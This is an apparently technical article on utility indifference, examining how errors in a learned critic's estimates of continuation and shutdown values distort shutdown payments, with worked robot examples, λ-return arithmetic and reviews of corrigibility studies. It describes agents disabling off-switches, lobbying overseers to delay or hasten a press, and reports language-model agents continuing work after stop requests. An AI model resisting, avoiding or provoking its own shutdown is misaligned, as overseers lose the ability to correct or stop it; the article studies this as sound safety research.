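# Estimating shutdown and continuation values from one learned critic

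## The shutdown payment and the two values behind it

Utility indifference is a way of designing an artificial agent so that it gains nothing by preventing or provoking its own shutdown. When someone presses the shutdown button, the agent receives an extra reward equal to the reward it expected from continuing minus the reward it expects while shutting down. If the amount is right, the agent is as well off as it would have been without the press, so it has no reason to try to make a press more or less likely.

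The papers that introduced the method mostly take the two expectations as given. An agent that learns by trial and error has to estimate them, usually with a single critic, a component that predicts future reward. Estimation errors then enter the payment and restore some of the incentive it is meant to remove. The several standard ways to train a critic produce different kinds of error. Nobody appears to have published an experiment that compares them on this payment, so the arguments for each rely on arithmetic with invented examples and on theorems and experiments about value differences in general.

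### Rewards, values and critics

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts over a series of time steps. At each step it is in a state, a description of its situation complete enough to predict what may come next. It takes an action and receives a reward, a number that scores what just happened. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions in each state. One run of the task is an episode, and the return is the sum of the rewards from the current step to the end of the episode. Many systems also discount rewards, so that a reward counts for less the later it arrives.

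Suppose a robot has ten steps left on its route. Each step gives a reward of 1 on average, with a standard deviation of 2, and there is no discounting. The rewards are partly random, so the return varies between episodes. The value of the robot's current state is the average return over all the ways the episode could unfold under its policy. Here that average is 10. A value function assigns a value to every state.

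The literature uses separate symbols for the true value function and the agent's estimate of it. For example, *Directly Estimating the Variance of the λ-Return Using Temporal-Difference Methods* (2018) uses a lowercase j for the true function and a capital J for the estimate. A critic is a learned estimate of the value function. In modern systems it is usually a neural network that maps a state to a number.

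A critic's estimates can be wrong because of bias or variance. If we collected data and trained the critic many times, bias would be the difference between the average estimate and the true value, and variance would measure how widely the estimates scatter around their average. Suppose the true value is 10 and the robot's designers estimate it from the return of a single episode. If the ten rewards are independent, this estimate has no bias but a standard deviation of 2√10, about 6.3, so it could easily be 4 or 16. A rule that always answers 8 has no variance and a bias of −2. The average squared error equals the squared bias plus the variance, so it is 40 for the single return and 4 for the fixed answer. With enough episodes, the average return would become the more accurate estimate, because more data reduces its variance but doesn't change the fixed answer's bias.

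### Why a reward maximiser cares about the button

Suppose a press sends the robot into a parking routine of two steps, each with an average reward of -0.5, after which it stays off for good. The continuation value, $V_N$, is the expected future reward under the agent's normal reward function if nobody presses the button. The shutdown value, $V_S$, is the expected future reward after a press, under the reward function that governs shutdown. For the robot, $V_N = 10$ and $V_S = -1$, so the gap, $V_N - V_S$, is 11. Without a shutdown payment, an agent that maximises expected reward would give up any amount of reward less than 11 to prevent an otherwise certain press, even if it had no fear of shutdown.

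In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) proved in a small model that a fixed payment for shutting down can give an agent a reason to prevent or cause its own shutdown. The agent acts, its programmers either press the shutdown button or don't, and the agent acts again. If it shuts down after a press, it receives the payment. For any action that lowers the chance of a press at some loss to the agent, a low enough payment makes the agent prefer that action to behaving normally. If the payment is high enough, the agent instead prefers an action that raises the chance of a press, even at some loss. Setting the payment too high is also unsafe, because an agent that cannot reach its own button might deliberately do harm so that its programmers press it.

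*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) restates a more general theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley. If an agent's preferences and planning meet six conditions, it will reliably prevent the shutdown button from being pressed when it prefers the prospect without a press, and reliably cause a press when it prefers the prospect after one. Repeated interruptions can also teach a reinforcement learner to avoid or seek them, according to *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal study of stop commands.

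Thorstad doubts that we can learn much about catastrophic risk from such results. Real agents may have many goals, including respect for human preferences, and whether self-preservation prevails depends on how those goals are weighted, which the theorems don't specify. This caution seems fair for AI systems in general, but it applies less strongly to an agent that is built to maximise expected reward and faces a gap of 11.

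Current language-model agents, which receive no shutdown payment, sometimes keep working after being told to stop. Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, inserted shutdown requests into recorded work sessions and collected 63,000 responses from seven models. The models failed to comply in 0.8% of cases on software repairs, 3.6% on command-line tasks and 1.4% in recorded conversations with developers. Some kept working even after a signature check confirmed that the request came from their operator. Depending on the setting, between 12% and 26% of the non-compliant responses put the task first, and another 5% to 14% said the work was nearly finished. This resembles the incentive in the theorems but is weak evidence for it, because a stated reason may not be the real one (as Biyani and colleagues point out) and because the most common reason on the command-line tasks was suspicion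 that the request was not genuine.

### The compensation formula

The idea of a shutdown payment equal to the difference between two values goes back to Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*. He imagined a person ready to detonate a device that would destroy an AI at the first sign of defection, and an AI that would therefore go after the detonator first. He proposed changing the AI's utility function but not its beliefs. In every world where the detonation happens, the new function subtracts the expected utility of such worlds and adds the expected utility of worlds with the same history where it does not happen. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, applied the same two corrections to an agent whose utility function changes, and Soares and colleagues formulated them for a shutdown button.

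The shortest version is in a blog post. Armstrong (2017), in *Indifference and compensatory rewards*, considers an agent with reward $R_0$ and policy $\pi_0$ that its designers want to switch to reward $R_1$ and policy $\pi_1$. The agent will neither resist nor cause the switch if it receives

$$V(R_0 \mid \pi_0) - V(R_1 \mid \pi_1),$$

where $V$ is the agent's own valuation of the reward it expects under each policy. With normal operation before the switch and shutdown after it, this is $V_N - V_S$.

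Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, give the formula in two forms, and the difference matters for anyone who has to learn the values. Their Definition 15 covers any agent that moves from reward $R$ and policy $\pi$ to reward $R'$ and policy $\pi'$ after time $t$. Just after the change it receives

$$C = W(\pi, R, h_{t+1}) - W(\pi', R', h_{t+1}),$$

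where $h_{t+1}$ is the history of observations and actions so far and $W$ is the agent's *estimate* of expected future reward. Definition 16 is for agents that maximise reward, and it swaps the estimates for true values:

$$C = V^*(R, h_{t+1}) - V(R', \pi_A, h_{t+1}).$$

Here $V^*$ is the value under the best possible policy and $\pi_A$ is the policy the agent actually follows. Their Theorem 17 says that such an agent acts optimally for $R$ up to the change and optimally for $R'$ afterwards. The theorem is about Definition 16. A learning agent is stuck with Definition 15, and the theorem gives it no guarantee when $W$ is off. (A critic that learns the value of a mediocre policy will also fall short of $V^*$, however good its data. The robot's policy is fixed, so that complication does not arise for it.)

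With exact values, one line shows that a press is neutral. After a press the agent has the shutdown value plus the payment:

$$V_S + (V_N - V_S) = V_N.$$

Adding $V_N$ removes the reason to prevent a press, and subtracting $V_S$ removes the reason to cause one or to set up rewards beforehand for collection afterwards. Armstrong and O'Rourke illustrate the subtraction with a machine that hands out "18 and over" wristbands at a concert door and later sells drinks to whoever wears one. With a plain reward for both jobs, the machine does best by giving everybody a wristband, which earns 0.99 on average, compared with roughly 0.50 for sorting people by how old they look. If the reward instead switches from sorting to selling and the payment is made at the switch, the subtracted term cancels the profit from the extra wristbands, so the machine sorts people by apparent age.

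A designer cannot calculate the payment once and keep it fixed. Soares and colleagues point out that an agent may start out indifferent to shutdown and then win the lottery. Normal operation is then worth far more than before, so the old payment is far too small. The payment must therefore depend on the agent's state when the button is pressed, and a critic can provide values that depend on state.

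The method has known flaws that a better critic would not fix, because they remain even when the values are exact. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) built a small game in which shutting down gives the agent exactly the reward it would otherwise have received from that point. The agent still avoided the state with the button whenever doing so brought even a trivial gain. Carey and Everitt (2023) show in *Human Control* that, under several assumptions, indifference ensures only that the agent obeys shutdown requests that actually arise, and that an indifferent agent may build subagents that do not shut down.

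### When the payment is wrong

The compensation is the payment the agent really gets, which is the *estimated* gap. The compensation error, $e$, is the compensation minus the true gap. Writing $\hat V_N$ and $\hat V_S$ for the critic's two estimates,

$$e = (\hat V_N - \hat V_S) - (V_N - V_S) = (\hat V_N - V_N) - (\hat V_S - V_S).$$

So $e$ is the critic's error about continuing minus its error about shutting down. If the critic overestimates both values by 3, the errors cancel and the payment is correct. The payment is off by 2 if the critic overestimates the value of continuing by 1 and underestimates the value of shutting down by 1.

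The agent ends up with $V_N + e$ after a press, so it gains from a press if $e$ is positive and from avoiding one if $e$ is negative. If a press has probability $p$, the agent's expected value is $V_N + p\,e$. An action that changes $p$ by $\Delta p$ but otherwise lowers expected value by $c$ is therefore worth taking whenever $e\,\Delta p > c$.

Suppose the robot's compensation is 9 when it should be 11, so that $e = -2$, and a detour that lowers its reward by 0.3 would cut the chance of a press from one half to one quarter. The detour avoids an expected loss of 0.5, so the robot gains by taking it. If the compensation were 10.5, the detour would avoid an expected loss of only 0.125 and would not be worth taking. Small errors are therefore tolerable as long as the robot must give up enough reward to interfere with the button. Soares and colleagues make this point in a footnote, adding that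 the compensation must be closer to the exact figure when interference takes less reward away. For an agent that can influence its overseers with almost no loss of reward, nearly any error is enough to make interference worthwhile. An error that varies from state to state causes a further problem, because the agent can gain by being in a state where the compensation is too high when the button is pressed.

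All of this measures the error against the true gap, which the agent's actual rewards reflect in the long run. Armstrong and O'Rourke would have the designer use the agent's own model for the calculation when that model differs from the truth.

Holtman (2020), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, gives an example of both signs. His simulated agent runs a car factory, and the public will press a button against petrol cars at the end of step six unless the agent lobbies them. Lobbying reduces the factory's output by a tenth for that step. Each petrol car earns a reward of 2 before the press, and Holtman varied the reward for each electric car afterwards. When the electric-car reward was also 2, the agent never lobbied. When it was 1.5, the agent spent five steps lobbying for delay, and the press came after step nine. When it was 2.5, the agent lobbied for haste, and the press came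 after step five. Holtman then restored the ordinary rewards and added a payment of the $V_N - V_S$ kind, and the lobbying stopped at every level of lobbying power he reports for that setup.

The simulation provides good evidence about incentives but none about estimation, because Holtman gave his agent perfect foresight. The agent calculates its two values by running a copy of its own universe.

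### The robot and its data

The robot has no such copy. Its designers have a log of past episodes, and two versions of what the button does.

| Version | After a press | $V_N$ | $V_S$ | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent shutdown | two parking steps, then off | 10 | −1 | 11 |
| Pause | two parking steps, then back on the route with nine steps left | 10 | 8 | 2 |

The parking penalty is the same in both versions, averaging 0.5 per step with a standard deviation of 0.5. In the pause version, the robot earns about 9 from the rest of its route, so a press is worth about −1 + 9 = 8.

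The log contains 1,000 continuing episodes and 20 pressed ones. Each episode shows only one branch, meaning the course of events after a press or after no press, so we can't observe what the robot would have earned on the same afternoon on the other branch. The gap therefore has to be calculated by subtracting one estimate from another, and the estimate of $V_S$ relies on only about a fiftieth of the data.

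The scarcity of pressed episodes is a bigger problem in the pause version than under permanent shutdown. If the steps are independent, the return of a pressed episode under permanent shutdown has a standard deviation of about 0.7, against 6.3 for a continuing one. In the pause version, a pressed episode includes nine steps of ordinary route, so its return has a standard deviation of about 6.0, nearly as high as a continuing episode's, and the gap to be estimated is only 2.

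The critic could be trained with any of three estimators. One-step bootstrapping trains it toward the next reward plus its current estimate for the next state. Multi-step returns add up several observed rewards before adding the critic's estimate for the state that follows, and eligibility traces, which are decaying records of recently visited states, can efficiently blend returns of many lengths. Full returns, also called Monte Carlo returns, add up all the rewards the agent received until the episode ended, without using the critic's estimates.

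*Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a broad overview of the field, treats one-step targets, full returns and the targets between them as one family, set by a parameter λ that runs from 0 for one-step targets to 1 for full returns. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives the usual account of the trade-off, in which a full return has no bias but sums the randomness of a whole episode, while a one-step target includes the randomness of only one step but also the critic's errors. Longer returns also carry information about a distant reward back to earlier states faster than one-step targets do, but they have more variance, as *Averaging n-step Returns Reduces Variance in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains.

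That account covers estimating one value, but the payment requires the difference between two, which raises questions that the usual tradeoff doesn't settle. Are twenty pressed episodes enough to average out the variance of full returns? Do the two branches return to the same later states, as they do after a pause but never after a permanent shutdown, so that a shared critic can use the same later estimates for both? Are the critic's errors about continuing and about shutting down similar enough to cancel, or do they add up? When the training data includes presses, does the estimate of continuing still describe a world in which nobody presses the button?

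## One-step bootstrapping of both values

A one-step target is the next reward plus the critic's current estimate for the next state, so the critic can learn after every step without waiting for the episode to end. The temporal-difference (TD) error is the target minus the critic's old estimate for the previous state.

Call $s_N$ the state in which the robot starts its ten remaining steps and $s_S$ the state in which it starts to park, and let a prime mark the state one step later. The two targets are

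$$Y_N = r_N + \hat V(s'_N), \qquad Y_S = r_S + \hat V(s'_S),$$

and subtracting them gives a target for the gap:

$$Y_N - Y_S = (r_N - r_S) + \hat V(s'_N) - \hat V(s'_S).$$

The true gap has the same form, with average rewards and true values. So the target's average error is the critic's error one step along the route minus its error one step into parking. If the critic rates both states 3 too high, the errors cancel and the target for the gap is still right on average, even though both values are wrong. Whether real critics make such similar errors is an empirical question.

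The target also has fairly low variance. It contains one random route reward and one random parking reward, so for a given critic its standard deviation is about 2.1. The difference between two full returns has a standard deviation of about 6.4 under permanent shutdown and 8.7 in the pause version.

*Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences* (Sutton, 1988) uses a board game to illustrate why a critic's next estimate can be a better training target than the final outcome. A player knows from long experience that a certain position loses 90% of the time. One day a position the player has never seen leads to that bad position, but the player happens to win. Learning from the outcome would rate the new position as good, whereas learning from the next estimate correctly rates it as bad, because the win came from luck later in the game. Sutton also compared the methods on 100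 training sets of ten simulated random walks, presenting each set repeatedly until the predictions settled. One-step learning had the lowest error and learning from final outcomes the highest.

The robot's pause version resembles the board game. Only 20 episodes contain a press, but each of them returns to a route that the critic has been trained on in 1,000 others. Under permanent shutdown, the parking states occur only in the episodes with a press, so the critic has no other data on them. Sutton also describes how the method can fail. The bad position might usually lose but always win when it follows the new position. If a paused robot drove the rest of its route worse than an unpaused one, and the state description left out the pause, a one-step critic would make the same mistake.

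### Neutrality with a wrong critic

The best argument for one-step values concerns the agent's choices more than the accuracy of the payment. Suppose an action earns a reward $r$ and is followed by a button press with probability $p$. If nobody presses, the critic values what comes next at $\hat V_N$. If somebody does, the agent collects the compensation and enters a state that the critic values at $\hat V_S$. The one-step value of the action is

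$$Q = r + p\,\big[(\hat V_N - \hat V_S) + \hat V_S\big] + (1-p)\,\hat V_N = r + \hat V_N.$$

The probability of a press no longer appears, and the derivation holds even if $\hat V_N$ and $\hat V_S$ are inaccurate. An agent that picks actions by these values will not give up any reward to make a press more or less likely. It may still choose badly for other reasons, such as heading for a state whose continuation value the critic overestimates.

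Suppose that, for the earlier robot whose compensation was 9 instead of 11, the critic's estimates are $\hat V_N = 9$ and $\hat V_S = 0$. As before, the robot can take a detour that gives up 0.3 to reduce the chance of a press from 1/2 to 1/4.

| | Straight on | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| One-step value, from the critic | 9.0 | 8.7 |
| True expected return | 9.0 | 9.2 |

The critic's estimates imply that the detour loses 0.3. It would actually raise the average return by 0.2, because the robot is left with 8 after a press and 10 without one.

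The same cancellation appears in an appendix by Armstrong and O'Rourke. They consider Sarsa, an algorithm that updates the value of an action toward the reward plus the discounted value of the next action the agent takes. If an overseer replaces the intended action $a$ with $a'$, the update uses the wrong value. Their corrective payment is

$$\alpha\gamma\,\big[Q(s', a) - Q(s', a')\big],$$

where $\alpha$ is the learning rate and $\gamma$ the discount factor. The payment removes the term for the overseer's action and restores the one for the agent's own, so the table of values changes exactly as if nobody had stepped in. Both numbers come from one table, and the table can be wrong.

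Q-learning updates toward the value of the best next action, so its estimates don't depend on the policy the agent follows. Armstrong explains that it therefore needs no compensating reward when the overseer changes the policy but not the reward. The robot can't rely on this, because a button press also changes its reward function.

### Actors trained on observed returns

The critic's arithmetic doesn't change the robot's true expected return, which is still $V_N + p\,e$, where $e$ is the compensation error. Some learning methods respond to that return directly. For example, a basic policy-gradient method runs whole episodes, adds up the rewards and makes the actions that preceded high totals more likely. Given enough episodes, it would teach the undercompensated robot to take the detour.

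The detour gains 0.2 per episode, but returns vary so much that it would take roughly 5,000 episodes of each kind for the difference to reach two standard errors. A long training run in simulation could easily include that many. Designers who trained several robots and kept the one with the highest average score would also be selecting on this difference.

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments for safety problems, makes a similar distinction between algorithms. In one environment, the agent can disable an off switch by stepping on a button. Q-learning is indifferent to interruption there, while Sarsa and policy-gradient methods are not, though a simple modification sometimes fixes them. The agent receives no shutdown payment when it is interrupted, so this result is a precedent for the objection but doesn't test it.

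An actor can also learn from the critic's TD errors instead of from returns. With one-step errors, the signal after the robot chooses between going straight and taking the detour is the same whether or not a press occurs, apart from the 0.3. The critic valued parking at 0 but parking brings −1, so the TD errors during the two parking steps add up to −1 on average. One-step learning assigns these errors to the parking states, which lowers the estimate of $V_S$ and raises the next payment without penalizing the earlier choice. A method that passed the errors back to earlier actions would lose this protection.

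The natural reply to the objection is that it uses the wrong standard. Armstrong and O'Rourke base the payment on the agent's own estimates and model, so a payment of 9 is correct for a robot whose critic estimates a gap of 9. This seems right for an agent that uses its critic to choose actions, which the consistency result would then protect completely. The result gives no protection for a policy trained on observed returns, because that training doesn't use the critic's estimate.

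### Payments from an older copy of the critic

The cancellation also requires the payment and the action values to come from the same version of the critic, which may not be the case in practice. Many systems keep a slowly updated copy of the critic to stabilise training, and many store past experience, including rewards, and replay it later. A payment stored as an ordinary reward reflects the critic at the time of the press, so it may be out of date when it is replayed.

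Write $\hat G_{\text{old}}$ for the gap according to the old copy and $\hat G_{\text{now}}$ for the gap according to the current one. After a press, the agent's current valuation is

$$\hat G_{\text{old}} + \hat V_S = \hat V_N + (\hat G_{\text{old}} - \hat G_{\text{now}}).$$

A press therefore looks better or worse than no press by the amount the estimated gap has changed since the copy was made. If both estimates have risen by 3, the gap is unchanged and a press looks no better or worse than no press. If the gap has grown from 9 to 10.5, a press appears to lose the robot 1.5. The detour lowers the probability of a press by 0.25, so it appears to save 0.375 for a loss of 0.3, and the robot takes it.

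This leftover incentive fades as the critic settles, even if it settles on wrong values. Designers can also remove it during training by recomputing the payment whenever they replay an old press, using the same copy of the critic that supplies the rest of the target.

### The short branch learns first

One-step learning moves information back by one state per update. The two estimates therefore improve at different speeds, because parking ends after two steps and the route ends after ten.

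Suppose every state except the final one starts with a value that is 2 too high. In each sweep, training simultaneously replaces every state's value with that state's average reward plus the previous value of the next state. After one sweep, only the values of states one step from the end are correct. The value at the start of parking is correct after two sweeps, and the value at the start of the route is correct after ten.

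| Sweeps completed | $\hat V_N$ | $\hat V_S$ | Compensation | Compensation error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | 12 | 1 | 11 | 0 |
| 2–9 | 12 | −1 | 13 | +2 |
| 10 or more | 10 | −1 | 11 | 0 |

The compensation starts out correct because the two errors match, but it becomes inaccurate when the critic starts to improve. For eight sweeps the robot receives 2 too much for a press, which gives an actor trained on observed returns an incentive to seek a press. If the values had started 2 too low, the actor would have had an incentive to avoid a press. If they had all started at zero, the compensation would have risen from 0 to 6 after five sweeps and reached 11 only after ten, so the robot would have received too little until then.

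In the pause version, both branches are long, with ten steps left for the continuing robot and eleven for the pressed robot. The errors match for the first nine sweeps. The payment is 2 too low after the tenth sweep, only because the branches differ in length, and is correct again after the eleventh.

Real training uses smaller adjustments, so errors shrink gradually instead of disappearing at a particular sweep. With a learning rate of 0.1, where each update closes a tenth of the distance to the target, the permanent-shutdown robot's compensation would be about 1.9 too high after 50 sweeps and still 0.9 too high after 100. Real training also doesn't visit both branches equally often. One pass through the robot's log updates each route state 1,000 times and each parking state 20 times. At the same learning rate, the continuation estimate has then lost its initial error, but the shutdown estimate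 is still 0.8 too high on average, which makes the robot's compensation 0.8 too low. The shutdown branch is shorter and needs fewer updates, but button presses are so rare in this log that its estimate takes longer to converge.

Sutton noticed the slow backward movement in the random walk. Pure one-step learning was no longer the best method when the learner saw each training set only once. Sutton suggested working backwards through stored episodes, so that each state learns from a successor that has just been corrected. For the robot, a single backward sweep with average rewards would correct both branches and eliminate the period of overpayment. *Recursive Value Learning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026) reports a modern version of the effect, in which training short-range estimates before the long-range ones that depend on them helped more as the horizon grew.

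A difference in length also matters after training has settled, because a neural network rarely fits all its targets exactly. In *Horizon-Scalable Q-Learning*, Xu, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) consider a deterministic chain of states whose final value is known. The residual at each state is the amount by which its estimate exceeds its one-step target. They show that the error in a state's value is exactly the sum of the residuals from that state to the end. If the residuals behave like weakly correlated noise, the typical error grows with the square root of the number of steps.

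For the robot with average rewards, the compensation error is the sum of ten route residuals minus the sum of two parking residuals. If the residuals are independent and each is typically 0.3 in size, the compensation is typically off by about 1.0. If every residual is +0.3, the continuation value is 3 too high and the shutdown value 0.6 too high, which leaves an overpayment of 2.4. So a bias that is identical at every step does not cancel when the branches differ in length. The training loss would show little sign of this error because it measures the residuals one at a time. *Offline RL with Hierarchical Action Chunking* (2026) gives a cruder bound that also grows with branch length. It limits the value error to the number of chained bootstraps times the largest error per bootstrap. Here the continuation value chains ten bootstraps and the shutdown value two.

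Experiments support the general pattern for single values. In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) built a "combination lock", a line of states in which the right action moves the agent forward and the wrong one sends it back to the start. They trained a one-step critic and a critic that adds up 64 rewards before bootstrapping, on locks of 256 to 4,096 states. The one-step version's performance fell faster as the locks got longer, and its value errors were high. A ten-step route is much shorter than these locks, and the experiment did not measure differences between branches. Still, it suggests that if a robot had thousands of steps left on its route but could park in two, its estimate of the value of continuing would be much less accurate than its estimate of the value of shutting down.

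### Rewarding both choices with one value

Hudson (2026), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, takes the idea of a single critic further and drops the subtraction. Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, posted the first version in October 2025, and the August 2026 revision contains the details below. The method gives the agent the ability to refuse a shutdown or any other update at no cost. Every action $a$ then comes in two versions: $a_0$ refuses any update that arrives during the action, and $a_1$ accepts it. The agent's reward is

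$$R_C(s, a_i) = Q(s, a_0) + \delta \cdot \mathbb{1}[i = 1].$$

$Q(s, a_0)$ is the critic's estimate of future reward under the original goal if the agent takes the action and refuses updates. If it accepts updates instead, it earns the same value plus a small bonus $\delta$. The agent receives the bonus whether or not a request arrives, so it has no reason to provoke one.

Before the bonus, going straight on is worth 10 to the robot and the detour is worth 9.7, whether it accepts or refuses. With a bonus of 1 for accepting, the best choice is to go straight on and accept, which is worth 11. Nobody has to estimate $V_S$, so the twenty pressed episodes no longer limit accuracy. If the critic is wrong about continuing by the same amount for every action, the ranking stays the same, but an error about one action can change it. For example, a critic that overrated the detour by 0.4 would lead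 the robot to disable its button. Hudson also notes that an action that prevents updates without any loss is not strictly discouraged.

The agent maximises only its immediate reward, which it receives after choosing an action but before carrying it out. This deals with a weakness in payments based on an agent's own estimates. In the forum post *Defining corrigible and useful goals*, Hudson points out that utility indifference gives an agent a strong incentive to manipulate its own beliefs, since a higher estimate of the value of continuing would bring a larger payment. Under the transformation, any tampering comes too late to change the reward for the action that caused it.

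The critic is an additional output, or head, on the network that chooses the actions. Because the critic and the action output share most of their processing, Hudson considers it reasonable to treat the critic's predictions as the agent's beliefs. When no update request arrives, accepting and refusing lead to the same future, so one observed transition can train both value estimates. When the agent accepts a request, the rewards that follow no longer show what refusing would have brought. The forum post proposes cutting off the observed rewards at that point and using the critic's value for refusing as the rest of the target. The agent must also sometimes refuse during training, or the critic would have no evidence about what refusal does.

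Hudson's appendix gives a training algorithm. The agent stores its transitions and learns from them only when its next chosen action is one that accepts updates. For each stored transition, the algorithm then works as follows:

1. It samples at least two possible actions in the next state and looks up the critic's value for the refusing version of each, adding $\delta$ to those that accept.
2. It averages these values, weighted by the policy's probabilities, and makes the actions that score above the average more likely.
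3. It trains the critic toward the observed reward plus the discounted value of the next state, without the bonus.

The critic's target is thus one-step, though Hudson says that longer ones could be used. The actor never learns from an observed return, so the objection about compensation error does not apply. A commenter on the forum post doubted that the method suits current systems, which mostly train policies by gradient, and Hudson replied by pointing to the sampling procedure in the first two steps. The commenter also worried that learning the value of refusal requires running an agent that refuses, which seems safe only in simulation. Hudson replied that a pretrained model would shorten this stage and that the danger applies to training advanced AI generally.

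Hudson tested the transformation in a gridworld, a small map of tiles. To reach a goal worth 32, the agent had to cross two tiles that each triggered a shutdown with 90% probability. Only one was the designated shutdown channel, which the agent could refuse. Each tile had its own button that disabled it. Hudson wanted the agent to disable the undesignated tile and accept shutdown from the designated one. Each agent practised on 512 episodes of good routes, in which it always refused shutdown, and then learned from 1,024 episodes of its own. Hudson ran each of five training methods with 64 random seeds.

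| Training method | Accepted shutdown, both tiles active | Accepted shutdown, only the designated tile active |
|---|---|---|
| Corrigibility transformation | 89% | 92% |
| Standard actor-critic | 6% | 8% |
| Reward of 2 for accepting | 6% | 8% |
| Reward of 128 for accepting | 9% | 9% |
| No ability to refuse | 0% | 2% |

Because the designated tile sent its signal only 90% of the time, the transformed agents accepted nearly every request. They also reached the goal in every run when that tile was off. The agents that could not refuse usually pushed the designated tile's button instead.

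The contrast is large, but part of it probably reflects how fast each method learns. An agent offered a reward of 128 for accepting shutdown and 32 for reaching the goal should accept, but these agents mostly refused. They had evidently not learned their incentives in 1,024 episodes, after practice that favoured refusal. The transformation gives its bonus at every step, while the agent gets the shutdown reward only after accepting a request. In Hudson's second gridworld, agents picked fruit, and some fruit triggered a change of goal. When fruit was plentiful, agents accepted 96% of updates with the large reward and 98% with the transformation. When fruit was scarce, they accepted 74% and 95% respectively.

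None of the five methods gave the agent $\hat V_N - \hat V_S$ as compensation, and Hudson did not vary the length of the critic's target. The results show that an agent can learn to accept shutdown using a critic's estimate of the value of refusing it, but they don't show whether this works better than compensation or whether one-step targets affected the result.

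## Multi-step returns and eligibility traces

One-step learning takes ten sweeps to carry information from the end of the robot's route back to its start, and for most of that time the payment is wrong. Targets that contain more of the observed rewards work faster. An n-step return adds up $n$ rewards before it uses the critic:

$$G^{(n)} = r_1 + r_2 + \dots + r_n + \hat V(s_n),$$

where $s_n$ is the state the agent reaches after $n$ steps. With $n = 1$ this is the one-step target. If the episode ends within $n$ steps, the critic's term drops out and the full return remains.

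A λ-return is a weighted average of all the n-step returns. The one-step return has weight $1-\lambda$, and each longer return has λ times the weight of the one before:

$$G^{\lambda} = (1-\lambda)\sum_{n \ge 1} \lambda^{n-1} G^{(n)}.$$

Setting λ to 0 gives the one-step target and setting it to 1 gives the full return. When an episode has $L$ steps left, every return of $L$ or more steps is the full return, which therefore has a total weight of $\lambda^{L-1}$. Most of the arithmetic for the robot depends on this weight. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) writes the average as a finite sum in this way.

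### Three steps from the end

Suppose the robot is in state A, three steps from the end of its route, and will pass through B and C. Its TD errors will be

$$\delta_A = r_1 + \hat V(B) - \hat V(A), \quad \delta_B = r_2 + \hat V(C) - \hat V(B), \quad \delta_C = r_3 - \hat V(C).$$

The one-step return differs from $\hat V(A)$ by $\delta_A$. The two-step return differs from it by $\delta_A + \delta_B$, because $\hat V(B)$ cancels, and the full return differs by the sum of all three errors. Averaging them with weights $1-\lambda$, $\lambda(1-\lambda)$ and $\lambda^2$ gives

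$$G^{\lambda} - \hat V(A) = \delta_A + \lambda\,\delta_B + \lambda^2\,\delta_C.$$

All three returns contain $\delta_A$, the returns that contain $\delta_B$ have a total weight of λ, and only the full return contains $\delta_C$. The error of a λ-return is thus a sum of TD errors, with later errors weighted less.

If the critic rates A, B and C at 5, 4 and 3 instead of the correct 3, 2 and 1, and every reward is 1, the TD errors are 0, 0 and −2. Only the last error reflects the critic's mistake, and it changes A's target by $-2\lambda^2$.

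The agent can make the same corrections without waiting for the episode to end. It keeps an eligibility trace for each state, a number that goes up by 1 when the agent visits the state and shrinks by a factor of λ on every later step. After each step, the agent changes every state's value by the learning rate α times the TD error times that state's trace. With λ = 0.9, the traces of C, B and A are 1, 0.9 and 0.81 when the TD error of −2 occurs, so their values fall by 2α, 1.8α and 1.62α, whereas one-step learning would change only C's value.

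A neural network needs one trace per weight. Each step adds the gradient of the current estimate, which measures how strongly each weight affects it:

$$z \leftarrow \lambda z + \nabla \hat V(s), \qquad w \leftarrow w + \alpha\,\delta\,z.$$

Sutton favoured exponential decay because it allows a running update, so the agent doesn't have to store the whole episode. The total weight change over an episode matches the λ-return's exactly only if the weights stay fixed until the episode ends.

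For the gap, the λ-return of a pressed episode is subtracted from that of a continuing one:

$$G^{\lambda}_N - G^{\lambda}_S = (\hat V_N - \hat V_S) + \sum_{i=0}^{9} \lambda^i \delta^N_i - \sum_{i=0}^{1} \lambda^i \delta^S_i.$$

The target corrects the current estimate of the gap by ten errors from the route and two from parking. (A press in mid-episode raises the further question of whether a trace should carry across it.)

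### An error on the route only

Take the permanent-shutdown robot, hold its critic fixed, and let the shutdown value be exact while every continuation value before the end of the route is 2 too high. Every n-step return shorter than ten steps then ends in an estimate that is 2 too high, and only the full return is right on average. The full return has weight $\lambda^9$, so the bias of the target is $2(1-\lambda^9)$. Each TD error contains one random reward with a variance of 4, and these are independent, so the variance of the target is

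$$4\,(1 + \lambda^2 + \dots + \lambda^{18}) = \frac{4(1-\lambda^{20})}{1-\lambda^2}.$$

| λ | Bias | Variance of one target | Mean squared error, average of ten targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 4.0 | 4.40 |
| 0.8 | 1.73 | 11.0 | 4.10 |
| 0.9 | 1.23 | 18.5 | 3.35 |
| 0.95 | 0.74 | 26.3 | 3.18 |
| 1 | 0 | 40.0 | 4.00 |

With ten targets the best λ is about 0.94, which gives a mean squared error of 3.17. With five targets the one-step target would be best, and with twenty the best λ would be about 0.97.

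The log has 1,000 continuing episodes, far more than ten, but a critic with a constant learning rate gives older targets less and less weight. At a rate of 0.1, its estimate is about as noisy as an average of 19 targets. The table also covers only one round of learning. *Analytical Mean Squared Error Curves for Temporal Difference Learning* (Singh and Dayan, 1998) derives exact expressions for how the bias and variance of such estimates change over many episodes, for critics that store one value per state.

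Fixed n-step returns do badly in this example because any return of two to nine steps has the same bias of 2 as the one-step target and $n$ times its variance. The λ-return improves on them only because it gives some weight to the full return, and a designer could add that weight directly. A target made of 47% one-step return and 53% full return would have a mean squared error of 2.3 with ten samples, lower than the λ-return has for any λ.

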